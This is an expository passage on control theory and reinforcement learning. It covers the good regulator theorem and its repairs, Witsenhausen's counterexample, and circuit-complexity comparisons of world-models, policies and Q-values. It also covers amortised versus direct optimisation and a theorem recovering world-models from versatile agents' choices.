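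u² + 1/(¼ + u²)

Certainty equivalence gives u = 0, with a cost of 4. A first push of about 0.87 in either direction reduces the cost to 1.75. Zero is a local maximum of the cost, so even a tiny push would be better than none. Sattar and colleagues prove that this can happen when the sensor is accurate compared with the controller's uncertainty about the state.

Belief-state planning can deal with the dual effect because it includes future uncertainty in the plan. In simulations by Sattar and colleagues of a system with six state variables, a planner predicted both the mean and the uncertainty of its estimate 15 steps ahead. Its penalty under the control objective was close to 40% lower than that of controllers that relied on certainty equivalence. It used slightly more control effort because it avoided actions near zero, which would have left the sensors providing almost no information.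 The planning takes a lot of computation, and it is still an open question how to design controllers that are guaranteed to keep such systems stable.

The dual effect thus rules out acting on a best guess, but an agent can still keep its belief update free of the reward.

### Two controllers that cannot talk

In 1968 Hans Witsenhausen found a different kind of failure in a problem with linear dynamics, Gaussian noise and quadratic costs. *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample* (Lu and Li, 2026) describes it as a problem for two controllers that share a goal but can't communicate. The initial state X₀ is drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The first controller sees X₀ exactly and applies a push U₁, which adds k²U₁² to the cost and changes the state to X₁ = X₀ + U₁. The second controller sees only X₁ plus noise of variance 1. Its push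 adds nothing to the cost, and the final cost is the square of the state's remaining distance from zero.

In the classic case, σ = 5 and k = 0.2. If the first controller does nothing, the second has an average squared error of 25/26, or about 0.96. The best pair of linear rules does hardly better, with an objective value that is also about 0.96.

In Witsenhausen's alternative, the first controller moves every positive state to +5 and every negative state to −5. The average squared push is about 10.1, which adds 0.04 × 10.1 ≈ 0.40 to the cost. The second controller can then almost always distinguish +5 from −5 through the noise, so it can cancel the state nearly perfectly. The total cost is about 0.40, less than half that of the best linear rules. Lu and Li used a numerical search to find a rule with a cost of about 0.17.

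The first controller's push also conveys information to the second controller. How the second controller should interpret its reading depends on the rule that produced X₁, but the best rule for the first controller depends on how the second will interpret that reading. A designer therefore can't finish the estimator before starting on the control rule.

Telsang, Djouadi and Charalambous (2025), in *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure*, found numerically that linear rules are best for some parameter values. Lu and Li proved exactly which values these are. If σ is at most 1/2, linear rules are optimal for every positive k. For larger σ, they are optimal only if pushing is penalized heavily enough, and the required k rises towards 2 as σ grows. Below that threshold, nonlinear rules do better because the penalty on pushing is low enough to make sending a message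 through the state worthwhile.

### Too little memory for a full belief

A single agent that forgets X₀ between its two moves is in the same position as Witsenhausen's pair. The separation principle assumes that the agent remembers everything useful, which can take an enormous amount of memory. If each of the maze's 180 boundaries might be open or shut, a full belief assigns a probability to each of 2¹⁸⁰ mazes. If the boundaries were independent, 180 probabilities would be enough, but two doors stop being independent once the agent learns that someone got through by one of them.

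Tottori and Kobayashi (2022), in *Memory-Limited Partially Observable Stochastic Control and its Mean-Field Control Approach*, point out that when the state varies continuously, representing an exact belief generally takes infinitely many numbers. The standard theory also assumes that memory is noiseless and that updating it carries no penalty. Tottori and Kobayashi instead fix the size of the memory in advance, then choose the rule for updating it together with the rule for acting. When memory is noiseless and updates are not penalized, their method recovers the Kalman filter for LQG problems. When memory is noisy or updates are penalized, estimation and control can no longer be optimized separately, and their joint design outperforms the standard controller.

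Limited memory is a bigger obstacle to separating estimation from control than limited sensing. In the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) setting of *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2016), an agent with limited sensing can still separate the two if its memory is unlimited.

When memory is limited, what an agent should remember depends on its goals. If the delivery robot can store only one bit about the door and has no lamp to check, it should record whether p is above 2/3. That bit is enough to choose the best route until the owner adds the 15-move penalty for the showroom, which raises the long route's total to 35 moves and lowers the threshold to 1/6. A robot at p = 0.6 should then take the short route and a robot at p = 0.1 should take the long one, but both have stored the same bit.

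## The good regulator theorem: remembering before the task is known

To handle its owner's new costs, the delivery robot would have had to store something closer to the probability that the door is open. A theorem about memory makes this precise. It came from an attempt to repair the older and far more famous *good regulator theorem*.

### What Conant and Ashby proved

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, claimed that a controller that is as successful and as simple as possible must be a model of the system it controls. If so, engineers would have to make models, and a brain would have to learn by forming models of its environment. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024) reports over 1,700 citations of the 1970 paper and a debate about whether it shows what its title claims.

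The theorem uses three variables. S is the state of the system, such as the flight of a pheasant. R is the regulator's response, such as a hunter's aim. Z is the outcome, which S and R determine together. Conant and Ashby call a regulator optimal if it makes the *entropy* of Z as low as possible. Entropy measures unpredictability in bits. An outcome that never varies has an entropy of 0, and a fair coin flip has an entropy of 1.

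In any given state, an optimal regulator can randomize only between responses that lead to the same outcome. If the responses led to different outcomes, shifting probability towards whichever outcome is already more common overall would make Z more predictable, so the regulator wouldn't be optimal. Conant and Ashby treat the remaining randomness as unnecessary complexity and remove it. This leaves a rule that assigns one response to each state, R = h(S), and they call a regulator that follows such a rule a model of the system.

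John Wentworth (2021) called this notion of a model "rather silly" in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*. A regulator that copies the state, h(s) = s, counts as a model. So does one that makes the same response in every state, because a constant is also a function of S.

A reader commenting on Wentworth's post pointed out that low entropy isn't the same as a good result either. For example, a city can send out street cleaners, but on half of all days the wind undoes their work. If the cleaners go out every day, the outcome has an entropy of 1 bit. If they never go out, the streets are always full of garbage, and the entropy is 0. Doing nothing is then the optimal regulator, and by the 1970 definition it is also a model of the city. Another reader replied that Conant and Ashby had only promised regular outcomes, which is true, but it greatly weakens the claim about brains.

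The proof also assumes that the regulator sees the state perfectly. Li and colleagues think the theorem is of little direct use for neural networks because its premises are so unlikely to hold in real settings.

### From behaviour to memory

Wentworth repaired the theorem in two stages. He first gave the regulator an observation X instead of the state S, and changed its goal from low entropy to high expected utility. An optimal regulator with no needless variation then behaves as if it had computed the *posterior* P(S | X), the probability of each state given the observation, and chosen its response from those probabilities alone. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) extends the result to entropy and stresses that the result concerns only behaviour. The controller that multiplies its sensor reading by −0.4 also behaves correctly, though it contains no estimate of the state.

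The second stage adds a memory and delays the task:

1. An observation X arrives.
2. The regulator stores a summary of it, M, and loses X.
3. A second input, Y, fixes the task. It carries no information about the state.
4. The regulator chooses an action R using only M and Y. The payoff depends on the action, the state and the task.

Wentworth gives four conditions under which M has to be a model in a more serious sense:

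- The regulator chooses optimally.
- Information arrives in stages, so the regulator has to keep some of it until it acts.
- Memory is costly, so M contains as little information as optimal choice allows.
- The set of possible tasks is rich enough. Whenever two observations lead to different posteriors, at least one task has a different best action after each.

It follows that two observations leave the same memory exactly when they lead to the same posterior. To see why, write U(s, r, y) for the payoff of action r in state s under task y. After observation x, the expected payoff is

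Σₛ P(s | x) · U(s, r, y)

The observation enters this formula only through the posterior. If x and x′ lead to the same posterior, they have the same best action in every task. A memory that distinguished them would waste space, which the third condition rules out.

Now suppose x and x′ lead to different posteriors but leave the same memory. By the fourth condition, some task y calls for one action after x and another after x′. The regulator has only M and y to go on, and these are identical in the two cases, so it acts the same way in both and gets at least one of them wrong. This contradicts the first condition. (Wentworth assumes that the best action is always unique, which avoids some bookkeeping about ties.)

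The regulator forms its memory, M, before it knows its task, so it has no goal to mix in yet. This is a stronger reason for keeping beliefs free of goals than the separation principle gave. M can reflect which tasks might come up, but not which one the regulator will be given.

### Three signals and two tasks

Suppose an agent sees one of three equally common signals in the evening, which imply a 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 chance of rain the next day. In the morning it must decide whether to carry an umbrella. It loses 3 points for carrying one and 10 for getting wet, so it should carry the umbrella when the chance of rain is above 0.3.

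If this is the only possible task, the agent should carry the umbrella after either of the last two signals, so a minimal memory stores them as one state. Now suppose the agent might instead have to decide whether to cancel a picnic. Cancelling means a loss of 7 and a rained-out picnic means a loss of 10, so the best choice changes when the probability of rain is 0.7. With both tasks possible, the agent needs three memory states.

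| Chance of rain | Umbrella | Picnic | Memory for the umbrella task alone | Memory for both tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | leave | hold | A | A |
| 0.5 | carry | hold | B | B |
| 0.9 | carry | cancel | B | C |

The smaller memory carries about 0.92 bits of information and the larger one about 1.58. When the smaller memory is in state B, the chance of rain averages 0.7, and the agent loses an average of 7 points whether it holds or cancels the picnic. An agent with the larger memory loses an average of 5 points after the middle signal and 7 after the high one, or 6 overall. Merging the two signals therefore raises the average loss by 1 point when the picnic decision follows either of them.

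The proof leaves open what form the memory takes. After the middle signal, it could contain the number 0.5, the letter B, or the instructions "carry the umbrella, hold the picnic". All three distinguish the same signals. The last is a small policy table, computed in advance for every task that might come up, so a memory can match the posterior perfectly without looking like a belief to someone inspecting it.

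### How rich real tasks are

The fourth condition is demanding. The umbrella and picnic tasks have the same best actions when the chance of rain is 0.35 as when it is 0.65, so they give the agent no reason to distinguish the two. If the chance can be any number from 0 to 1, no finite list of such tasks forces the agent to store it exactly. One reader of Wentworth's post conceded that the condition might fail for a neural network in training, and suggested that the network would store whatever had mattered to its performance so far. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proved a similar result. Low average regret (a small average shortfall from the best possible performance) forces an agent to have belief-like memory, but only for distinctions that its tasks test.

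At the other extreme, the later task might be any decision problem with finitely many actions. *Statistical reduction before the target is known* (De Heide, 2026) considers this case with finitely many possible states and observations. A summary of the data then preserves the best achievable performance on every later task if and only if it is *sufficient*, meaning that the discarded details carry no further information about the state. This result is a special case of work by Blackwell and Bahadur in the 1950s. If no two observations have the same implications for the state, the agent can't compress its data at all without doing worse on some task.

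Not knowing the task in advance can also increase the amount of data needed. De Heide imagines m independent quantities, each either positive or negative, and an investigator who takes noisy readings of one at a time. Someone names the quantity whose sign they want only after the readings stop. For a given error rate, the investigator needs exactly m times as many readings on average as for a single known target. With 20 quantities, 95% of the readings are irrelevant to the question. De Heide warns against generalizing the factor, because it depends on each reading being informative about only one quantity.

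Most agents presumably fall somewhere between these extremes. In *Why Finite Intelligence Works in an Infinite World*, Soltanalian (2026) defines the least information an agent must retain to perform every possible task within a chosen margin of how well it could with the full evidence. If the evidence is two fair coin flips and the only possible task is to predict the first, an agent that remembers the second wastes a bit of memory. The number of tasks matters less than how much they share. A thousand decisions that all change at a 0.3 chance of rain need no more memory than the umbrella decision alone. Soltanalian also proves that two families of tasks can distinguish the same pairs of worlds and contain equally hard individual questions, yet need different amounts of memory.

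These results account for the information an agent has, but not the computation needed to use it. Suppose an agent receives its evidence in a scrambled form that is easy to produce but infeasible to undo. The scrambled evidence contains all the information in the original, so in principle the agent could answer any question about the original. But Soltanalian shows, under a standard assumption in cryptography, that for some simple questions no efficient procedure would do noticeably better than guessing.

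### What the memory leaves out

Wentworth wrote that M "definitely has to store exactly the posterior". A reader objected that the whole regulator encodes the posterior, and M alone may not. In the rain example, the letter B would work just as well if the middle signal implied a 0.4 chance of rain. Even someone who knew both M and the rule that turns memories and tasks into actions could infer from the two tasks only that the chance lies between 0.3 and 0.7. The objection seems right, and it matters for correcting the agent's beliefs, because nobody can write a new belief into M without knowing how the rest of the agent interprets it.

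A posterior over the present state is also different from a transition function. An agent can store a 0.5 chance of rain and have no record of how clouds move. Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, separate the two in a setting where the agent isn't told which of several environments it is in. Suppose two buildings have identical-looking junctions, but the exit is through the left door in one and the right door in the other. The agent always reaches the junction, loses 10 points if it chooses the wrong door, and in either building scores on average at most 1 point below the best possible. If later rewards aren't discounted, it can choose the wrong door at most 10% of the time. Someone who saw only its memory at the junction could therefore name the building correctly at least 90% of the time.

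But that memory might be a single bit, which is far less than a map of either building. To connect memory to the environment's dynamics, Yamin and colleagues add *probe goals*, for which the value of an action equals a prediction about the next state. If the memory contains enough information to estimate those values for a wide range of probes, it also contains enough to reconstruct approximate transition probabilities. Richens and colleagues prove a related theorem, that the transition function can be recovered from the choices of an agent that can pursue many multi-step goals.

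### Beliefs that an observer supplies

Other papers keep the 1970 slogan true by changing what "model" means. In Ruffini's *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025), for example, a regulator contains a model of the world if knowing the regulator shortens the shortest program that describes the world. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) makes the model part of an observer's interpretation. Its theorem covers every successful regulator in a deterministic world that changes in discrete steps, including agents that can't observe their whole environment.

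The observer decides which combinations of agent state and environment state count as good. The agent is a good regulator if there is some set of good combinations that the agent and environment never leave once they are in it. The observer takes the environment states paired with each agent state in that set to be the ones the agent believes possible. Virgo and colleagues prove that these attributed beliefs always update consistently. After each action and sensor reading, the new belief includes every possibility that the old belief and the reading leave open, though the agent may forget some detail.

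This applies even to a thermostat, which one critic commenting on the 2025 generalization said regulates without modelling anything. In a simple example, the room warms by 1 °C per step when the heater is on and cools by 1 °C per step when it is off. The thermostat switches the heater off when the temperature reaches 21 °C and on when it falls to 19 °C. If the good range is 19 to 21 °C, the heater is on only at 19 or 20 °C and off only at 20 or 21 °C, so an observer can read "on" as the belief that the room is at 19 or 20 °C.

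This is much weaker than Wentworth's result. The beliefs are sets of possibilities with no probabilities attached, and they depend on the observer's choices. An observer who accepts anything from 18 to 22 can read the same "on" as a belief that the room is between 18 and 21. The beliefs can also be trivial. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop, which has only one state and so one unchanging belief. They contrast this with a detective, whose attributed beliefs would change with every clue. They reject Conant and Ashby's advice that a designer should always start by building a model.

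The beliefs the observer attributes to the thermostat aren't separate from its goal, either. Suppose the owner raises both switching points by 5 °C while the heater is on and the room is at 20 °C, and the observer moves the good range up to match. "On" now stands for the belief that the room is at 24 or 25 °C, although the room hasn't warmed and the sensor's reading hasn't changed.

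## When the rules of a task are short and its solution is long

In the maze, the transition table was about 13 times as large as a policy for one goal. In chess, by contrast, the rules fit on a few pages, but a policy that lists the best move in every position would be far too long to write down. In a task like this, an agent might do better to learn the rules and work out its moves from them, even if it only ever has one goal.

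A table is rarely the shortest description of what it contains, so theorists need a measure of size that allows for compression. One option is to count the parts of the smallest circuit that gives the same outputs as the table.

### Measuring a rule by its circuit

A Boolean circuit computes an answer from bits using three kinds of gate. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one input is 1, and a NOT gate reverses its input. The circuit's *size* is its number of inputs and gates. Its *depth* is the number of connections on the longest path from an input to the output. Gates at the same depth can work at the same time, so depth roughly measures the time the circuit needs. It is similar to the number of layers in a neural network.

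Limiting a circuit's depth can make the circuit enormous. Suppose a circuit must compute whether 20 bits contain an even number of 1s, a property called *parity*. It can process the bits one at a time, tracking whether the count so far is odd. That takes four gates for each of 19 steps, or 76 gates, but the depth grows with every extra bit. If the circuit is limited to one layer of AND gates feeding a single OR gate, it needs a separate AND gate for each of the 2¹⁹ = 524,288 patterns with an even number of 1s. A few more layers help, but at any fixed depth the size grows faster than any fixed power of the number of bits.

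Zhu, Huang and Russell (2023), in *On Representation Complexity of Model-Based and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, built a task around parity. The state is a row of bits, each action flips two of them, and the agent earns a reward when every bit is 0. A small, shallow circuit can compute the rules, because each bit's new value depends on its old value and on whether the action flips it. But flipping two bits never changes an odd number of 1s into an even number. The agent can therefore reach the reward only from a state with an even number of 1s, so any circuit that computes a state's value must also compute its parity.

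The main result covers a broader class of tasks, in which a pointer moves along the row. At each position, the agent either flips the bit or lets the pointer move on. Once the pointer is at the end and the row matches a target pattern, the agent earns a point for every step it has left. With seven bits and 15 steps, the pointer uses seven steps and each wrong bit uses one more, so an agent that starts with three wrong bits can earn 15 − 7 − 3 = 5 points. The best possible score is 8 minus the number of wrong bits, which is enough to tell whether most of the bits are wrong. Shallow circuits also need a very large number of gates to compute a majority.

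Zhu and colleagues prove that in every task of this kind, constant-depth circuits of polynomial size can represent the transition and reward functions, but constant-depth circuits for the optimal Q-values must be exponentially large. (Polynomial size grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of bits.) The result also holds for most randomly chosen conditions on when a flip takes effect, which correspond to the rules about legal moves in chess.

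Acting well in these tasks is easy, though. With the pointer, the agent should flip a bit if it differs from the target. In the parity task, it can keep flipping the first two 1s. An agent that learns a policy directly never needs the difficult Q-values.

Feng and Zhong (2023), in *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning*, also found that a neural network with very few layers can represent everything in the pointer task, including the Q-values. Each unit in the network adds up its inputs, so a few layers are enough to compute a majority. They therefore needed a harder problem to find a gap that matters for neural networks.

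### A dinner for difficult guests

Suppose a host must make n yes-or-no decisions about a dinner, such as whether to serve fish. Each of n guests names three wishes and is satisfied if at least one of them comes true. The host wants to know whether any dinner would satisfy every guest. Logicians call this problem *3-satisfiability*, or 3-SAT. Anyone can check a proposed dinner quickly, but no known method answers the host's question in polynomial time for every list of wishes. The problem is *NP-complete*, which means a fast method for it would also give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check.

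Feng and Zhong turned 3-SAT into a task for an agent. In terms of the dinner, it works like this:

- *State:* the guests' wishes, the current decisions (all "no" at first) and a step counter.
- *First action:* 0 gives up, and 1 starts planning the dinner.
- *Next n actions:* each one settles the next decision, with 0 for no and 1 for yes.
- *Reward:* at the end, 1 if every guest is content, 0.5 if the agent gave up at the start, and 0 otherwise.

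Suppose the decisions are fish, music and candles, in that order. Ann wants fish, music or candles. Ben wants candles, no fish or no music. Cal wants music, no fish or no candles. An agent that plays 1, 0, 1, 0 starts planning, rejects fish, accepts music and rejects candles. Ann is satisfied because there is music, Ben and Cal are satisfied because there is no fish, and the agent earns 1.

Each rule is easy to write as a circuit. An action changes at most one decision, plus the counter. To check the reward, the circuit looks up which wishes came true, combines each guest's three wishes with an OR gate, and feeds the results into one AND gate. Extra guests make this circuit wider but no deeper.

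The hard choice is the first action, whether to start or give up. Starting is worth 1 if some dinner would satisfy everyone and 0 if none would, while giving up is always worth 0.5. The agent should therefore start exactly when such a dinner exists. A policy that always makes this choice correctly solves 3-SAT, and so does a function that gives the correct Q-value for starting. If a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is true, no neural network with a fixed number of layers and polynomial width can represent either the policy or the function. Feng and Zhong show that the same construction works for any NP-complete problem.

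The task is hard only if the agent has to handle every possible list of wishes. For one fixed list with 100 decisions, the best plan is at most 101 bits long, so the agent could store it, as it could store a policy for one fixed maze. NP-completeness also concerns the worst case, and many lists are easy to solve.

### Model, policy and value

In another of Feng and Zhong's tasks, the state contains a circuit and a record of the gates the agent has worked out so far. Each action computes one gate, and the agent earns a reward if the output gate turns out to be 1. The best policy is simply to compute the first unfinished gate whose inputs are ready. But to know the value at the start, the agent has to know the final output, and for some circuits it probably can't get that without working through a long series of gates.

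In the table, "easy" means that a shallow neural network of reasonable size can represent the function.

| Task | World-model | Best policy | Optimal Q-values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer and target pattern | easy | easy | easy (but hard for shallow circuits) |
| Dinner (3-SAT) | easy | hard | hard |
| Working out a circuit | easy | easy | hard |

Feng and Zhong conclude that the world-model tends to be the easiest to represent, followed by the policy and then the Q-values.

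The second half of this ordering holds quite generally. An agent with the optimal Q-values can find a best action by picking the one with the largest Q-value, so the Q-values can't be much simpler than a best policy unless there are a vast number of actions. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help* (2026) gives a family of tasks in which an expert's Q-values are easier to represent than the expert's policy. This doesn't contradict the ordering, because one Q-function fits all the experts even though they behave differently. That Q-function doesn't determine which action a particular expert would take, which matters more to someone trying to copy that expert than to someone who just wants a good action.

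A policy is often simpler than the values because it only has to change where the best action changes. The delivery robot's expected number of moves depends on the exact probability that the door is open, but its choice of route changes only when that probability crosses 2/3. *A Geometric Theory of Decision Boundaries in Structured Markov Decision Processes* (2026) makes a similar point about a class of well-behaved tasks, where the values can keep getting more complex as the number of states grows, while the number of actions limits the complexity of the best policy.

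The first half of the ordering is much less secure. Suppose a slot machine displays one of 2²⁰ patterns. Each pull costs a coin, pays back half a coin and changes the pattern according to an arbitrary table. The table has 2²⁰ entries of 20 bits each, or about 21 million bits, but the best policy is never to play. Feng and Zhong acknowledge that worlds with complicated transitions and no rewards are exceptions to their ordering, and suggest that such cases may be "pathological". That dismissal seems too quick. The air in a room moves in extremely complicated ways, but a thermostat only has to compare one temperature with two limits.

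### Fitting networks to simulated robots

Both papers used MuJoCo, a physics simulator for robots, to test whether ordinary control tasks follow the ordering. The method was to train an agent, record what it did, and train small neural networks to reproduce each function from the recordings. The networks should make larger errors on functions that are harder to represent.

Zhu and colleagues used five simulated bodies: Ant, Hopper, HalfCheetah, Walker2d and InvertedPendulum, which balances a pole on a cart. In their main test, they used networks with two hidden layers of 32 units and did five runs per body. In every case, the error was much larger for the Q-values than for the transition and reward functions.

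Feng and Zhong added the policy to the comparison. They used HalfCheetah, Humanoid, InvertedPendulum and Ant, with networks of two or three layers, 16 or 32 units per layer, and 30,000, 100,000 or 300,000 recorded examples. They divided each network's typical error by the standard deviation of the quantity it predicted, so a network that always guessed the average would score 1 and a perfect one would score 0. Across all bodies and settings, the error was largest for the Q-values, smaller for the policy, and smallest for the transition and reward functions.

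These results fit the theory, but they probably make the world-model look somewhat better than it would be in use. A robot's position changes little in one time step, so a network can predict much of the next state by copying the current one. The recordings also come from a trained agent, while a planner has to predict the results of actions that a trained agent would avoid.

### A short model can be slow to use

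A simple world-model usually takes fewer examples to learn than a complex one. The number of examples a learner needs typically grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate rules, and a simple target lets the learner choose from a smaller set. Feng and Zhong suggest that this helps explain why agents that learn a model often need less experience than agents that don't.

But the model of the dinner task doesn't contain the answer to 3-SAT, so an agent that stores only the rules still has to find a dinner. With 100 yes-or-no decisions, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible dinners, and trying them all at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years. Better search methods can avoid most of this work on many lists, but no known method does so on all of them. The short model saves storage, but the agent has to do the search when it makes a decision. Feng and Zhong treat errors in planning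 as a separate matter, so their ordering doesn't show which agent takes fewer resources to run.

Learning a policy doesn't remove the difficulty either. If a shallow network can't represent the best policy, it will get some lists wrong no matter how long it trains. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) applies the same reasoning to the training of language models, where one network often estimates how well another's unfinished answer will turn out. A correct estimate may take more steps of reasoning than a network can fit into a single pass.

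### Paying for inference once

In *Orthogonality is expensive* (2023), the researcher Beren Millidge argued that completely separating world-model, planner and goal usually takes more resources than it is worth. The title refers to the *orthogonality thesis*, the claim that an AI system could combine any level of intelligence with almost any goal. Several readers objected that the thesis concerns only which systems are possible. The version posted with their replies limits the argument to systems that can switch between arbitrary goals while running.

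In *Deconfusing direct vs amortised optimization*, Millidge distinguishes two ways of finding a good action. A *direct* optimiser searches for an answer each time it meets a new situation, while an *amortised* one learns from many solved cases and then produces an answer with one quick evaluation. A chess program that searches needs only the rules and a lot of computing, while a purely amortised one would have to see millions of games. A reader gave an example from language models. A developer can have a model write many answers and use a scoring program to pick the best, which is slow every time, or train the model in advance to write answers that score well, so that one attempt is enough.

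Millidge argues that mixing knowledge and goals saves an agent work in three ways. The agent does most of its inference during training, so each later decision takes little computation. It doesn't have to learn features of the world that don't affect its reward, such as the patterns on the slot machine. It can also exploit patterns that recur in its task. For example, a robot that always delivers to the same desk can learn to turn left at the lift without representing the rest of the building.

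All these savings depend on the goal staying much the same. Millidge accepts that a policy learned for one reward may be very bad for another, and that an agent can't recover information it ignored in training. If the robot's owner moves the desk to another floor, the habit of turning left is useless and the robot has no map for planning a new route. Millidge therefore describes a trade-off with many intermediate designs. One is AlphaGo, a Go program that searches through possible moves but uses learned networks to suggest promising ones and to judge positions without playing them out. Millidge thought a mostly amortised hybrid was the most likely design for advanced AI, but was "still highly uncertain on this point".

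### When the separate model pays for itself

The trade-off can be written as a comparison of two total costs. Suppose an agent will have G goals, one after another, and make D decisions for each. The other quantities are:

- W, the cost of learning a world-model
- P, the cost of planning one decision
- L, the cost of learning a policy for one goal
- E, the cost of running that policy for one decision

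An agent with a separate world-model learns it once and plans every decision. A mixed agent learns a new policy for each goal and then acts cheaply:

Separate = W + G·D·P

Mixed = G·(L + D·E)

The separate model is cheaper when

G · [L − D·(P − E)] > W

The expression in square brackets is what the agent saves on each goal by planning instead of learning a policy. Over enough goals, these savings will offset the resources used for the world-model, but only if the expression is positive.

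Suppose W is 100,000 seconds of computing, L is 20,000, P is 1 and E is 0.01. With 10,000 decisions per goal, the agent saves 20,000 − 9,900 = 10,100 seconds on each goal, so the separate design takes less total time from the tenth goal onwards. At ten goals, it takes 200,000 seconds and the mixed design takes 201,000.

| Decisions per goal | Saving per goal | Goals needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 19,010 | 6 |
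| 10,000 | 10,100 | 10 |
| 30,000 | −9,700 | never |

Beyond about 20,200 decisions per goal, planning every decision takes more computing than learning a new policy for each goal. Finding the real amounts of computing requires experiments that train both kinds of agent on the same data.

The agent can also combine the two methods. Once it has a world-model, it can practise a new goal inside the model and save the result as a policy. If the practice takes 5,000 seconds, a goal with 30,000 decisions takes 5,300 seconds in total, compared with 20,300 for the mixed agent. By the seventh goal, the agent has made up the time it spent learning the world-model, which it would never do in this case by planning every decision. This assumes that the model is accurate enough for a policy practised in it to work in the real world.

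The mixed agent can improve too, because what it learns for one goal may help with the next. Suppose it takes 20,000 seconds to learn its first policy but only 2,000 to learn each later one. With 1,000 decisions per goal, an agent that plans every decision now needs 82 goals to come out ahead, instead of six. One reader of Millidge's post suggested that large pretrained models already work somewhat like this, since they can pursue any goal that would be plausible in their training data. The mixed agent saves time only on goals that resemble earlier ones. If a goal depends on something the agent never had a reason to learn, learning the policy takes 20,000 seconds again.

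## Recovering a world-model from agents never given one

An agent that masters many goals has more reason to learn how its world works than an agent with only one. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that a sufficiently versatile agent must learn this. If an agent does well enough on a wide range of goals that take several steps, someone can work out an approximate transition function from its choices alone. The result holds however the agent was made, even if no one gave it a world-model or trained it to build one.

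Planning turns a world-model and a goal into a policy. Inverse reinforcement learning, an older line of research, infers the goal from a world-model and a policy. Richens and colleagues infer the world-model from a policy and its goals.

### Either-or goals

The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- The world has finitely many states and at least two actions. Its transition probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
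- The agent sees the whole state, takes the goal as an input, and chooses its actions without any randomness.
- A goal is a sequence of steps, such as reaching one state, taking a certain action there and landing in another state. A goal can also offer a choice between several sequences. Its *depth* is the number of steps in the longest sequence.
- For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The number δ is the agent's *failure rate*.

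The goals useful for extracting an agent's world-model are those that offer it a choice. Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine or find an engineer. If a competent robot goes to find the engineer, the repair was probably the less promising option.

To measure a probability this way, suppose a delivery robot's building has a sticky door that opens on 70% of pushes and then swings shut again. An experimenter who doesn't know this figure tells the robot to do one of two things:

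- turn left, then push the door ten times and have it open at most k times
- turn right, then push the door ten times and have it open more than k times

The turn commits the robot to one of the options but doesn't affect the door. With k = 6, the chance of more than six openings is 65%, so an optimal robot turns right. With k = 7, the chance of at most seven openings is 62%, so it turns left. The experimenter raises k one step at a time until the robot first turns left. This happens at 7 out of 10, which gives an estimate of 0.7.

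A less competent robot makes the result less precise. If its failure rate is 0.5, it may choose an option only half as likely to succeed as the better one, so the switch could come at 6, 7 or 8. More pushes make the result more precise, because the share of successful pushes in a long series is nearly always close to the true probability. Each push adds two steps to the goal (making the attempt and getting the result), and the first turn adds one, so a goal with 25 pushes has depth 51.

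If p is the true probability of a transition and p̂ is the estimate, the theorem guarantees that

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The table gives the bound for a common transition and a rare one.

| Failure rate δ | Goal depth n | Bound when p = 0.5 | Bound when p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 51 | 0.105 | 0.021 |
| 0.1 | 501 | 0.033 | 0.007 |
| 0.9 | 501 | 0.100 | 0.020 |

The last row describes a poor agent, which may succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible one. Its choices still determine the common transition's probability to within 0.1, because the goals are so deep. The rare transition's probability is harder to recover because, at depth 51, the error bound is twice the probability. The agent could therefore perform this well while treating the transition as impossible.

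When a world involves no chance, p is 0 or 1 and the bound is zero. In the maze, a single attempt is therefore enough to show whether the door between squares 37 and 38 is open. The experimenter tells the agent to do one of two things. It can move north first and later step east from 37 onto 38, or it can move south first and later try to step east from 37 without reaching 38. Only one of these is possible, and an agent with any failure rate below 1 has to choose it. The experimenter can therefore tell from its first move whether the door is open, without looking inside the agent.

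If the agent is wrong about the door, its choices reveal the mistake. Richens and colleagues show that when an agent is competent by the standards of its own world-model, the same procedure recovers that model, whether or not it is true, with the same bound on the error.

### Agents with only immediate goals

The argument fails for an agent whose goals concern only the next state. Suppose such an agent has two buttons and must light a lamp with a single press. The agent should press the left button if it works 90% of the time and the right one 60%, and also if the figures are 20% and 10%. To act perfectly, it needs to know only which button is more likely to work.

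Richens and colleagues prove that even an optimal policy for immediate goals can't be used to bound any single transition probability. They consider worlds in which every action has the same effect. If a lamp is equally likely to light whatever the agent does, every choice is optimal, so the agent's choices carry no information about how often the lamp lights.

The sticky-door goal is more informative than the lamp goal because it compares an unknown probability with a number the experimenter picked, such as six openings in ten, while the lamp goal compares two unknown probabilities.

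The theorem requires the agent to be good at only a few simple either-or goals for each transition, about one for each value of k. But ordinary tasks rarely involve goals like opening a door at most six times in ten. A robot trained only on deliveries might do badly at them, and then the theorem would guarantee nothing about its model of the world.

### An experiment with 20 states

Richens and colleagues tested their method in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action could lead to at most five next states. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random movement, with ten agents for each amount. They then used a simplified version of the either-or procedure with goals of depth 10 to 600.

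For the agents with the most experience, the average error in a recovered probability fell from 0.066 at depth 10 to 0.034 at depth 50 and 0.031 at depth 600. For those with the least, it fell only from 0.171 at depth 10 to 0.155 at depth 600. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply to any agent, but the error still shrank with depth at about the predicted rate.

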